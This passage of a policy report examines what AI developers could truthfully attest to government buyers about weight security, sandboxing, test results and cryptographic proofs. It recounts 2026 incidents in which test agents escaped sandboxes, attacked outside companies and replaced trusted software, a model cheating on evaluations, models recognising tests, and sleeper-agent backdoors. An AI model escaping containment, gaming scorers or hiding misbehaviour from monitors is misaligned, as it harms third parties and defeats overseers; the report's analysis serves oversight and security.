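The two interests overlap a little. An agency that had the model fine-tuned on its records would care about theft because a thief might extract some of those records. Anyone with a stolen copy can also practice attacks on it in private and then use them on the agency's chatbot.

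Theft and sabotage also require different defenses, because a thief needs permission to read the file and a saboteur needs permission to change it. A hash or digital signature can reveal a changed file but doesn't prevent copying. A limit on outbound traffic slows copying but doesn't stop an employee from editing the file in place. Task PS.1.3 in the NIST profile covers both threats, so a developer that attests to it should describe its defenses against each. A confidentiality claim is pointless for an open-weight model, but integrity still matters because many copies circulate.

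### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues wanted to give developers and policymakers a shared language for describing how secure a set of weights is. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, which fall into nine categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. One category is running unauthorized code, for example through an unpatched software flaw, and another is using compromised credentials. RAND wrote in a newsletter that the methods range from basic social engineering, such as tricking an employee, to a military takeover.

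The researchers then estimated which attackers could use each method and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
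| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

"We protect our weights" is true even if a company has only put a password on the folder. "We meet level 3" is a much stronger claim, because a single unhappy engineer who leaves with a copy could show it to be false. But a developer that claims level 3 does not promise to keep the weights from a foreign intelligence service, which is probably the attacker that national security officials worry about most.

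The phrase is still ambiguous. The report also recommends preliminary benchmarks for the levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer could therefore mean that it has put in place every measure in the level 3 benchmark, which is a process claim that an inspector can check, or that a crime syndicate could not steal its weights, which is a prediction about other people's skill. A developer would be wise to sign only the first claim and to name the edition of the benchmark, because the measures date from 2024 and a syndicate with capable AI agents may be a stronger attacker than the researchers had in mind.

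The levels also rate resistance to theft. Many of the same measures would hinder a saboteur, but an agency worried about tampering should ask about it separately.

A developer that is strong in most areas can still be easy to rob. Imagine that it has a 98% chance of stopping each of the 38 methods, and that these chances are independent. Its chance of stopping all of them is

0.98³⁸ ≈ 0.46

A real attacker wouldn't try all 38 methods, and the chances aren't independent, since one good control can block several of them. Even so, a developer that meets "nearly all" of a benchmark may be much further from the level than that sounds.

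### What an assessor would need to see

An assessor checking a level 3 claim would probably start by asking for a list of every copy of the weights. There are usually more copies than expected, including backups, intermediate versions from training, and copies on the servers that handle customer requests. For each copy, the assessor needs to know which people and automated programs can read it and which can change it, and needs logs showing which of them have done so.

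The assessor should then try to steal the weights. Level 3 includes attacks by insiders, so the test should start from an ordinary engineer's account rather than from outside the network. If the developer has a two-person rule, the assessor can check whether one person can get around it, perhaps by copying a backup.

Limits on outbound traffic are worth testing because weights files are large. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying the file takes 23 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. The assessor would want to know whether the limit applies to every route out and whether anyone responds to alarms.

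When testers try to steal the weights and fail, the strength of that evidence depends on how capable they were. If three testers fail after two weeks, that is some evidence that the weights are secure against opportunistic criminals, but little evidence that they are secure against a syndicate that can spend six months. The attestation should therefore state how many testers took part, how long they had and what access they started with.

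### What developers say about their weights

Anthropic is unusually open about its plans. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it hopes and expects that its measures will keep its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. This is honest but hard to test. Most attackers are not very skilled, so the quoted claim, read literally, might be true of a company at level 2.

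In the roadmap, Anthropic also aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The company notes in the same passage that security depends on the weakest link, so a majority is an odd target. Anthropic redacted details from the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, get the full version. An agency could reasonably ask to see it in confidence.

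Some of Anthropic's other statements are specific enough to sign. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The statement about access would be better with numbers, since the reduction could be small or large. To address integrity, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the model's answers come from a particular set of weights.

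OpenAI has disclosed less about the security of its weights. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, it moved the weights of the models most involved into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys, according to its technical report on the incident. The response was sensible, but it suggests that the earlier controls were looser.

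Neither company uses RAND's levels in these statements. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and getting solidly to level 3, with some perhaps starting on parts of level 4. The speaker added that no developer states this publicly, so the estimate is one person's informed guess. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, level 5 has no standard for companies to adopt yet, but a group called the SL5 Task Force is working on one.

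Outsiders have publicly checked very little of this. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings about the July incident, but that is different from assessing how well it guards its weights. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research also spent six days on OpenAI's premises and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though METR stated that no unexplained redaction was important to its conclusions. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists what they did not examine, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. To judge how secure either company's weights are, a buyer therefore has to rely mainly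 on that company's word.

### Two escapes in 2026

In the common form's first claim, the producer attests that it separates and protects its development environments (PO.5.1). Events in 2026 made this claim much harder for a model developer to sign, although it looks like one of the easiest.

OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct internet access. The agents (copies of a model that work on a task by running commands) were supposed to work alone, but they could all reach an internal service for installing software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to leave each other messages and get onto the internet.

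According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. OpenAI says they gained access to production credentials and limited internal data at Hugging Face.

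The agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. Still, replacing trusted software is close to what the SolarWinds intruders did, and it makes the incident an integrity problem as well as a breach of someone else's network.

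OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The security company Irregular was running the test environment. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic realized that a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. Their task was to break into a fictional target, and in one case the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

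The earliest of these incidents was in April, and Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July. The Office of Rep. Casar objected in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

### Whether the claim would have been true

If an OpenAI executive had signed the first claim that summer, whether it was true would depend heavily on the date, setting aside that the form covers only code.

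| Day of signing | What had happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Many test workloads shared one credential for the package service | The staff who had designed it that way | Probably, as a description of practice |
| June 15 | Agents had reached the internet through the service | An internal team, since late May | Doubtful, and the signer should have asked |
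| July 7 | Agents had taken over the service, and staff had rebuilt it | The incident responders | Arguably, because staff had closed the known routes |
| July 21 | Agents had attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own cluster | Senior management | No |

The May signature is the most interesting. OpenAI had a practice of separating its environments, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" this sandbox. A signer who promises to follow a practice hasn't promised that it will work. But the form also describes the environments as "secure", and a skeptic could argue that environments sharing a credential were never properly separated.

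By June, the problem is what the signer knew. A chief executive could easily have been unaware of a few odd test runs, but signing without asking the teams that run the environments might count as reckless disregard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late June, responders traced an alert to the agents' use of the package service and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

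Someone signing an attestation on July 7 would have known about a serious break-in and a repair that appeared to have worked, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI's practices failed in June but hadn't changed, so a signature from May would also have stayed in force all summer. An attestation for models should also require developers to report a known failure within a fixed number of days.

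Anthropic's evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and the faulty environment belonged to a contractor. An Anthropic executive might therefore have signed the first claim truthfully on any day from April to July, while the company's models were getting into other people's networks. The claim would have been of little use to a buyer. Extending it to every place where the model runs before release, including a contractor's machines, would help.

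Anthropic had wrongly told the model, in the instructions for each test, that the environment had no internet access. The company believed this, but later conceded that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing could have revealed the mistake. A statement to a buyer based on the same unchecked belief would have been just as wrong.

### When the model is the intruder

The practices in the first claim are designed for outside attackers and human insiders, but in both companies' incidents the actor was the product under development. Multi-factor authentication stops an outsider who has stolen a password, but OpenAI had given its agents the credential they started with. Logging who has access to what helps catch an employee who misuses it, but the agents were programs that were supposed to be there.

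Treating the model as another insider, which would bring it under RAND's level 3, is a reasonable start. But unlike a human insider, a model can run as hundreds of copies that work all night and share every discovery, and it may have been instructed to find security flaws. A level 3 developer that had planned for one dishonest engineer might not be ready for 700 agents.

OpenAI argues that the old security fundamentals still matter, such as giving each program only the access it needs and keeping systems apart. This seems right, since many of its planned fixes are stricter versions of familiar controls, with several independent barriers so that one flaw is not enough to get through. Anthropic similarly admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, and it now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems among the risks it must guard against. The first claim is still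 worth having, but it needs additions.

Developers could also monitor what the model is doing during tests. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company believes the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident. An alert is also not enough if the people who respond to it let the test continue, as happened in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and a developer could attest to a rule like that.

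Testing the model's character cannot yet replace containing it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of misbehavior this severe from its pre-release audits.

The developer could also have the model itself attack the sandbox first. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do this under close supervision, without internet access, and to verify the sandbox's settings before every evaluation. The result would be good but limited evidence. If a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that its chance of escaping is below 1% per attempt. But OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. A 1% chance across 20,000 agents would mean about 200 escapes, and an agent that gets out may tell the others how.

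A developer that had done this work could sign the statement "On December 1, every machine on which we train or test this model blocked outbound traffic by default, and the model had failed to escape in 300 supervised attempts." The work would not support the broader claim "Our models cannot get out of the environments where we develop them", because that would also cover undiscovered flaws and models more capable than the one tested.

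## Claims about how a model was tested

A test result is a process claim, so a developer can sign it and an inspector can compare it with the log. But a true result may mean very little to a buyer who doesn't know the conditions of the test. If a developer reports only that 300 escape attempts failed, the buyer doesn't know which version of the model it tested, what tools the model had, or whether the developer left out an attempt that succeeded.

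### What a test result has to specify

If a developer signs the statement "Our model refused 98% of harmful requests," the buyer needs six more pieces of information to check or interpret it.

| What to state | Example | How a true result could mislead without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The hash of the weights, plus the instructions, filters and settings in use | The developer tested with stricter filters than it sells |
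| Test set and any overlap with the training data | 2,000 requests that an outside firm wrote in October; a search found no copies in the training data | The model had already seen the requests and the right responses |
| Tools and effort | Testers had two weeks and could reword each request 50 times | Testers asked each question once |
| Scoring rule | Any usable instructions count as a failure; people checked 200 of the automatic grades | Any answer that began with an apology counted as a refusal |
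| Who ran the test | A firm that the developer paid and whose report it could review | The buyer assumes that the tester was independent |
| Withheld results | The developer ran four refusal tests and reports all four | The developer reports the best of 20 |

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose most of this, including conflicts of interest. It advises them to withhold test questions that could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data. A developer could still show those questions to the agency in confidence.

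It is easy to overlook how hard evaluators tried to draw out a model's abilities. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), warns that a model may have abilities it doesn't display under default settings. A developer that wants to show its model can't help with a cyberattack therefore gets a more reassuring result by making less effort to draw out that ability. The guide also warns of the opposite error, where evaluators tune their prompts so closely to a test that the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

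Withheld results can make an otherwise careful claim misleading. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 tests. If the developer runs 20 batches of 100 tests, the chance that at least one batch has no failures rises to 62%, and the developer could truthfully sign a statement about that batch alone.

Public reporting falls far short of what the table lists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many developers use to compare models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic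 settings on average, and the developers supplied 0.0%. The results came largely from leaderboards and evaluation software, so the study may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, so a buyer can rarely compare two sources. When different organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, which describes the same project, treats a missing field as "a claim not made". A buyer would do well to treat anything missing from an attestation the same way.

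Official guidance is most detailed on automated tests of capability, which matter least for these attestations. The International Network's guide covers those tests but leaves out refusal tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a similar limit in the agency's draft AI 800-2, although NIST hopes better evaluation will inform decisions about buying AI. A developer that wants to sign a statement about refusals will have to define more of the test on its own.

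### One test, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

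| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same. One reason is that, according to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so judging a few attempts differently can change the estimate a lot. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

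The right rule depends on what the buyer wants to know. An agency that plans to use the model for real work should count cheating as failure, because a program that copies the expected answer hasn't done the job. An official worried about dangerous abilities has reason to distrust the lowest figure, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. A developer could truthfully attest to any of the three figures, so the attestation has to state which rule was used. It should also describe how the testers looked for cheating, because any they miss counts as success.

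The same evaluation shows why "an independent group tested our model" is too vague to sign. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says there was an informal understanding that this review was only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Its own measurement was too uncertain to support this, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

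### Benchmarks with faulty tasks

A developer can follow a clear scoring rule exactly and still get a misleading score if the tasks are faulty. OpenAI found this flaw in two of the most widely used programming benchmarks. In both, a model receives a description of a problem in a real software project and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the problem description, so many correct solutions failed. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark,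 because OpenAI had picked out the tasks most likely to be faulty.

OpenAI also found that the models had been trained on some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. The tasks come from public code that many developers use for training, so a developer could train on the test's tasks without meaning to.

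OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports 200 broken tasks out of 731 (27.4%) by one review method and 249 (34.1%) by another. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rate of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. At least 56 of the passes must therefore have been on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the higher count. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects'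 own histories.

If a developer signed the statement "Our model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro" before the audit, the statement was true and still is, but a buyer should now give it much less weight. A useful attestation would name the benchmark edition and any faults the developer knows about, and commit the developer to telling buyers about serious faults that emerge later.

Secret tests help with contamination. ISED recommends withholding a large share of each test set and having impartial third parties run it. NIST has started a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, though it will begin with models that interpret images. But outsiders can't inspect a secret test for faulty tasks, which is how they found many of the faults in public tests.

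### What a clean result rules out

The arithmetic for sampling training documents also applies to tests. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester gives it n independent requests of the same kind. The chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

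| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A result with some failures also needs a range. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, its failure rate on similar requests is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, so the buyer should allow for as many as 18,000 failures in a million requests. ISED wants such a range reported for almost every evaluation, and gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. Their ranges overlap, so the second model may be no better.

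The formula assumes the tests are independent. If a developer writes 100 requests and has a program reword each one 100 times, it has 10,000 prompts but may not have much more evidence than 100 would give, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. The formula also assumes the grader is always right. If an automatic grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles. The International Network recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample, which would let the developer estimate how many failures the grader misses.

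The most important condition is that the limit covers only inputs like those in the test. Ten thousand requests in English are weak evidence about requests in Swahili, and typed questions are weak evidence about instructions hidden in a document the model reads. A determined attacker also wouldn't pick requests at random, but would look for wordings that the tester missed. Even an attacker who did no better than the tester would have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure in another 10,000 attempts if the true failure rate were at the limit, and software can easily make that many attempts.

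### Models that recognize a test

Relying on these claims assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. There is evidence that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to work out how the scorer would grade them, which requires knowing that they were being graded.

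A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. It might act as it would in real use, or take more risks because it treats the test as harmless. The buyer's concern is a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Hubinger and colleagues trained sleeper agents that switched behavior in response to a cue as small as the year in the prompt, and an artificial-looking test could provide a similar cue.

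Suppose that a model recognizes a fraction r of the tests and never fails those, but fails at rate p on the rest and in real use. Only (1 − r)n of the tests then reveal anything about real use, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/((1 − r)n)

If the model recognizes 90% of 10,000 tests, a clean result is no stronger evidence than passing 1,000 ordinary tests, and is compatible with 3,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognizes all of them, the result puts no limit on p. The developer usually doesn't know r. It can count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but the model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

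Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real requests and realistic files. The results can still be hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from Sol's misbehavior because the model cheated openly and OpenAI caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't determine whether a model has improved or learned to hide its misbehavior, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A buyer with only a signed test result would find it even harder to tell.

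### When the model changes

A signature on the common form also covers later versions. This works for claims about development practices but not for test results, which apply only to the version tested. CISA asks for a version number only "if applicable", and a producer that replaces its model but keeps its practices doesn't have to report the change. A refusal test that a model passed in March could therefore appear to cover a version retrained in June.

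Booth and colleagues recommend under PW.8 that developers retest a model after retraining it or adding data. Other changes can matter just as much, such as rewriting the standing instructions, loosening a filter or connecting the model to a customer's email, and a developer can make them without changing the weights. ISED lists instructions and settings among the things that can alter a result, so these changes should also prompt a new test.

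A developer could solve most of the problem by making separate claims about its testing practice and its test results. A claim about practice, such as "We run this refusal test before we release any new version", can safely cover future versions. A result, such as "The model complied with none of the requests", should apply only to the version with the stated hash and settings. Customers who use the model over the internet can't check the hash, so the developer should also promise to tell them when it switches versions, unless it can use protected hardware to prove which weights it ran.

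Cost limits how much testing a developer can repeat. Rerunning 10,000 automated prompts after a small update is cheap, and Booth and colleagues suggest building automated tests into the development process. But two weeks of work by skilled attackers is expensive, and a company that updates its model every week can't repeat it each time. The attestation should list which tests the developer repeats for each version and give the date of the last full round of testing.

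### System cards and signed statements

Many developers already publish test results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, its risks and the developer's tests. Booth and colleagues mention system cards as one possible form of documentation. A card can run to many pages and discuss failures that a government form has no room for, so an agency that received only a short attestation would learn less than someone who read the card.

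A system card is written for a general audience and is not a promise to a buyer. The developer chooses what to include, and no executive has to sign it on the company's behalf. It usually describes the model at release, while an agency may be using a later version with different filters. A misleading card can still get the company into legal trouble, especially if the company submits it with a bid, but the government would first have to show that the card was part of what it was paying for. A signed statement to the agency makes that connection much clearer.

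A system card and an attestation could be used together. Booth and colleagues recommend providing hashes or digital signatures for a model's documentation as well as for the model. A developer could give the hash of its system card and attest that the results in the card are accurate and apply to the version the agency will use, and that the developer has listed every test it ran on certain subjects. The agency would then have both the card's details and a person accountable for them.

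Lawyers may remove anything frank from a document that an executive has to sign, since nobody currently has to publish an embarrassing test. Limiting the signature to a few results that the agency cares about would reduce the pressure to rewrite the rest. Fixed headings, as in the list of gaps, would make any missing test obvious.

A developer with complete records could sign "On November 16, the model with this hash complied with none of the 10,000 harmful requests in the attached test, under the attached settings and scoring rule, and we ran no other refusal tests on this version." It could not responsibly sign "The model will comply with fewer than one harmful request in a million." A model that passes all 10,000 tests could still fail on 300 in a million similar requests, and real users will write requests unlike any in the test.

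## Signatures, hardware and cryptographic proofs as evidence

A developer can state the hash of the model it tested, but a customer who uses the model over the internet has only the developer's word that the same model is answering. Most claims about training also rest on the developer's word. Technical proof is the only grade of support that doesn't depend on trusting the developer, and researchers have built several kinds for models. Some are ready to use today, while others work only on very small networks.

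### Signing a model

A buyer can use a hash to check that two files are the same, and a digital signature to check who published the hash. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version in April 2025, after a year of work by staff at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It works in three steps:

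1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
2. The developer signs the manifest, either with its own key or through Sigstore. Sigstore is a free service that issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with, for example, a work account, and records the signature in a public log.
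3. The buyer's copy of the tool hashes the files again and checks that the signature belongs to the identity the buyer expected.

A valid signature proves that someone in control of the signing identity signed exactly those files. The buyer can rely on it only if they know the right identity and nobody has hijacked the account or stolen the key. The signing tool handles models of any size, and most of the time it takes is spent on hashing. Hashing a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes.

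Model signing is the most mature of these methods. OpenSSF (2025) published a specification in June 2025, and HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalog and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, are adopting it. However, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labeled the software "Alpha" that October. Google (2025) listed dataset signatures as a future goal.

One objection to using signatures as evidence is that a bad model can carry a valid one. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data, its signature on the backdoored weights will still be valid.

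The objection is correct, but a signature still rules out much tampering. Someone who breaks into a model-sharing site and swaps the weights, or uploads an altered copy under a similar name, can't produce the developer's signature. An agency that checks the signature every time it loads the model would also notice if an intruder had edited the weights on the agency's server. And if a backdoor turns up in a signed file, the developer will struggle to argue that somebody else added it after release. A signature doesn't protect against changes made before signing, which is when the SolarWinds intruders inserted their code.

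### Signed build records

To learn what happened before signing, a buyer needs a record of how the developer made the weights. One model for this is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework used by software companies. Under SLSA, the build system records the source code, the build steps and the hash of the finished program. At the first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, and at the third, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the programs it builds.

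A GitHub post by ralphbean, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, suggests using signed records of how a model was produced alongside model signatures and bills of materials. The training platform would sign a record listing the hash of the program it ran, the manifest of the data it used and the hash of the weights it produced. A buyer could then check that the released weights came from the declared run and not from a later, undisclosed round of fine-tuning.

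The record takes almost no work to produce, whatever the size of the model, but it is only as trustworthy as the platform that signs it. A small software company can use an outside build service, whereas a large AI developer may train on a cluster that its own staff administer. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July 2026, and an intruder with that much control might be able to make the platform sign a false record. Support for signed provenance is also less developed for models than for ordinary software. *Signing ML Artifacts*, from the Coalition for Secure AI, lists it as an aim for future releases of the OpenSSF tool.

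### Hardware attestation of training

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor can sign a statement, called a hardware attestation, about which code it ran there. A buyer who relies on this attestation trusts the chip's manufacturer more and the developer less.

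Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used an Intel processor to produce hardware attestations of training:

1. The processor loads the training program into the trusted execution environment and hashes it.
2. The program hashes the data and settings as it reads them.
3. It trains the model and hashes the resulting weights.
4. The processor signs these hashes with a key that should never leave the hardware.
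5. The buyer checks the signature against Intel's certificates, and checks that the program's hash belongs to a program that someone trustworthy has reviewed.

The largest model had 14.7 million weights and predicted from a photograph whether a person was under 30. Training took almost 11 hours, and hashing and signing added 1.4 seconds.

Language models are harder because they need graphics processors (GPUs), and their training data may not fit in protected memory. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, dealt with both problems by pairing an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. Their training program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap them at any moment, so it hashes each record as it arrives. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order of arrival. The researchers instead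 multiply the hashes together, using arithmetic modulo a large prime:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

Here dᵢ is the record at position i in the dataset. The product is the same whatever order the records arrive in, but it changes if someone alters a record or moves it to another position.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used this method to train GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch. The hashing and signing made training 5.6% slower. Fine-tuning a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights took 1.4% longer. They compared these times with a machine already running in protected mode, so the percentages exclude any slowdown from that mode itself.

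The experiments used a single GPU, while the largest models train on many thousands. The researchers leave training across several machines to future work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls training large modern models inside trusted execution environments impractical. Its design runs fine-tuning on ordinary hardware, records cryptographic commitments during training, and uses the trusted environment only for checks.

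Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. This is a serious gap when the developer owns the machines, because the buyer relies on the hardware to prevent the developer from making false claims. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge its attestations, and Duddu and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that obtained such keys from Intel's technology. Hardware attestation is therefore more convincing when the machines belong to a cloud provider and the developer has no physical access to them.

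### Hardware attestation of tests

Testing a model takes far less computing than training it, so hardware attestation of test results is closer to practical use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a developer that won't hand over its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its questions. Both check that the trusted execution environment is running the agreed program, then send it their encrypted material. The program runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a hardware attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

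A customer can later use the model in another trusted execution environment, which stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the one in the log. This would let online customers confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested, which they can't do now.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's hardware. Because that hardware had no protected GPU, the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the trusted execution environment, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on the GPU. Newer hardware has removed much of this slowdown. On the H100, Chantasantitam and colleagues' method increased the time for tests of the same model by 0.4% to 11%, again compared with a machine already in protected mode.

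Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model to four bits per weight. The compressed version, whose score was the one attested, answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

This method would stop a developer from inventing a score or testing a different model from the one it named. It wouldn't reveal faulty questions, a model that recognizes the test, or earlier attempts that the developer ran privately elsewhere.

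### Re-running part of the training

An auditor without special hardware can check a training run by repeating some of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this under the name proof-of-learning, originally so that a developer could show that a model was its own work. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals, and records the data used between them. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment passes if

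distance(saved checkpoint, re-run checkpoint) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε allows for small rounding differences between processors. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that results can differ even on the same hardware if the operations run in a different order.

Other researchers soon found ways to fake these records (e.g. Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*). A dishonest developer can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or craft data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. It can also join the beginning of one run to the end of another and smooth over the gap with made-up checkpoints.

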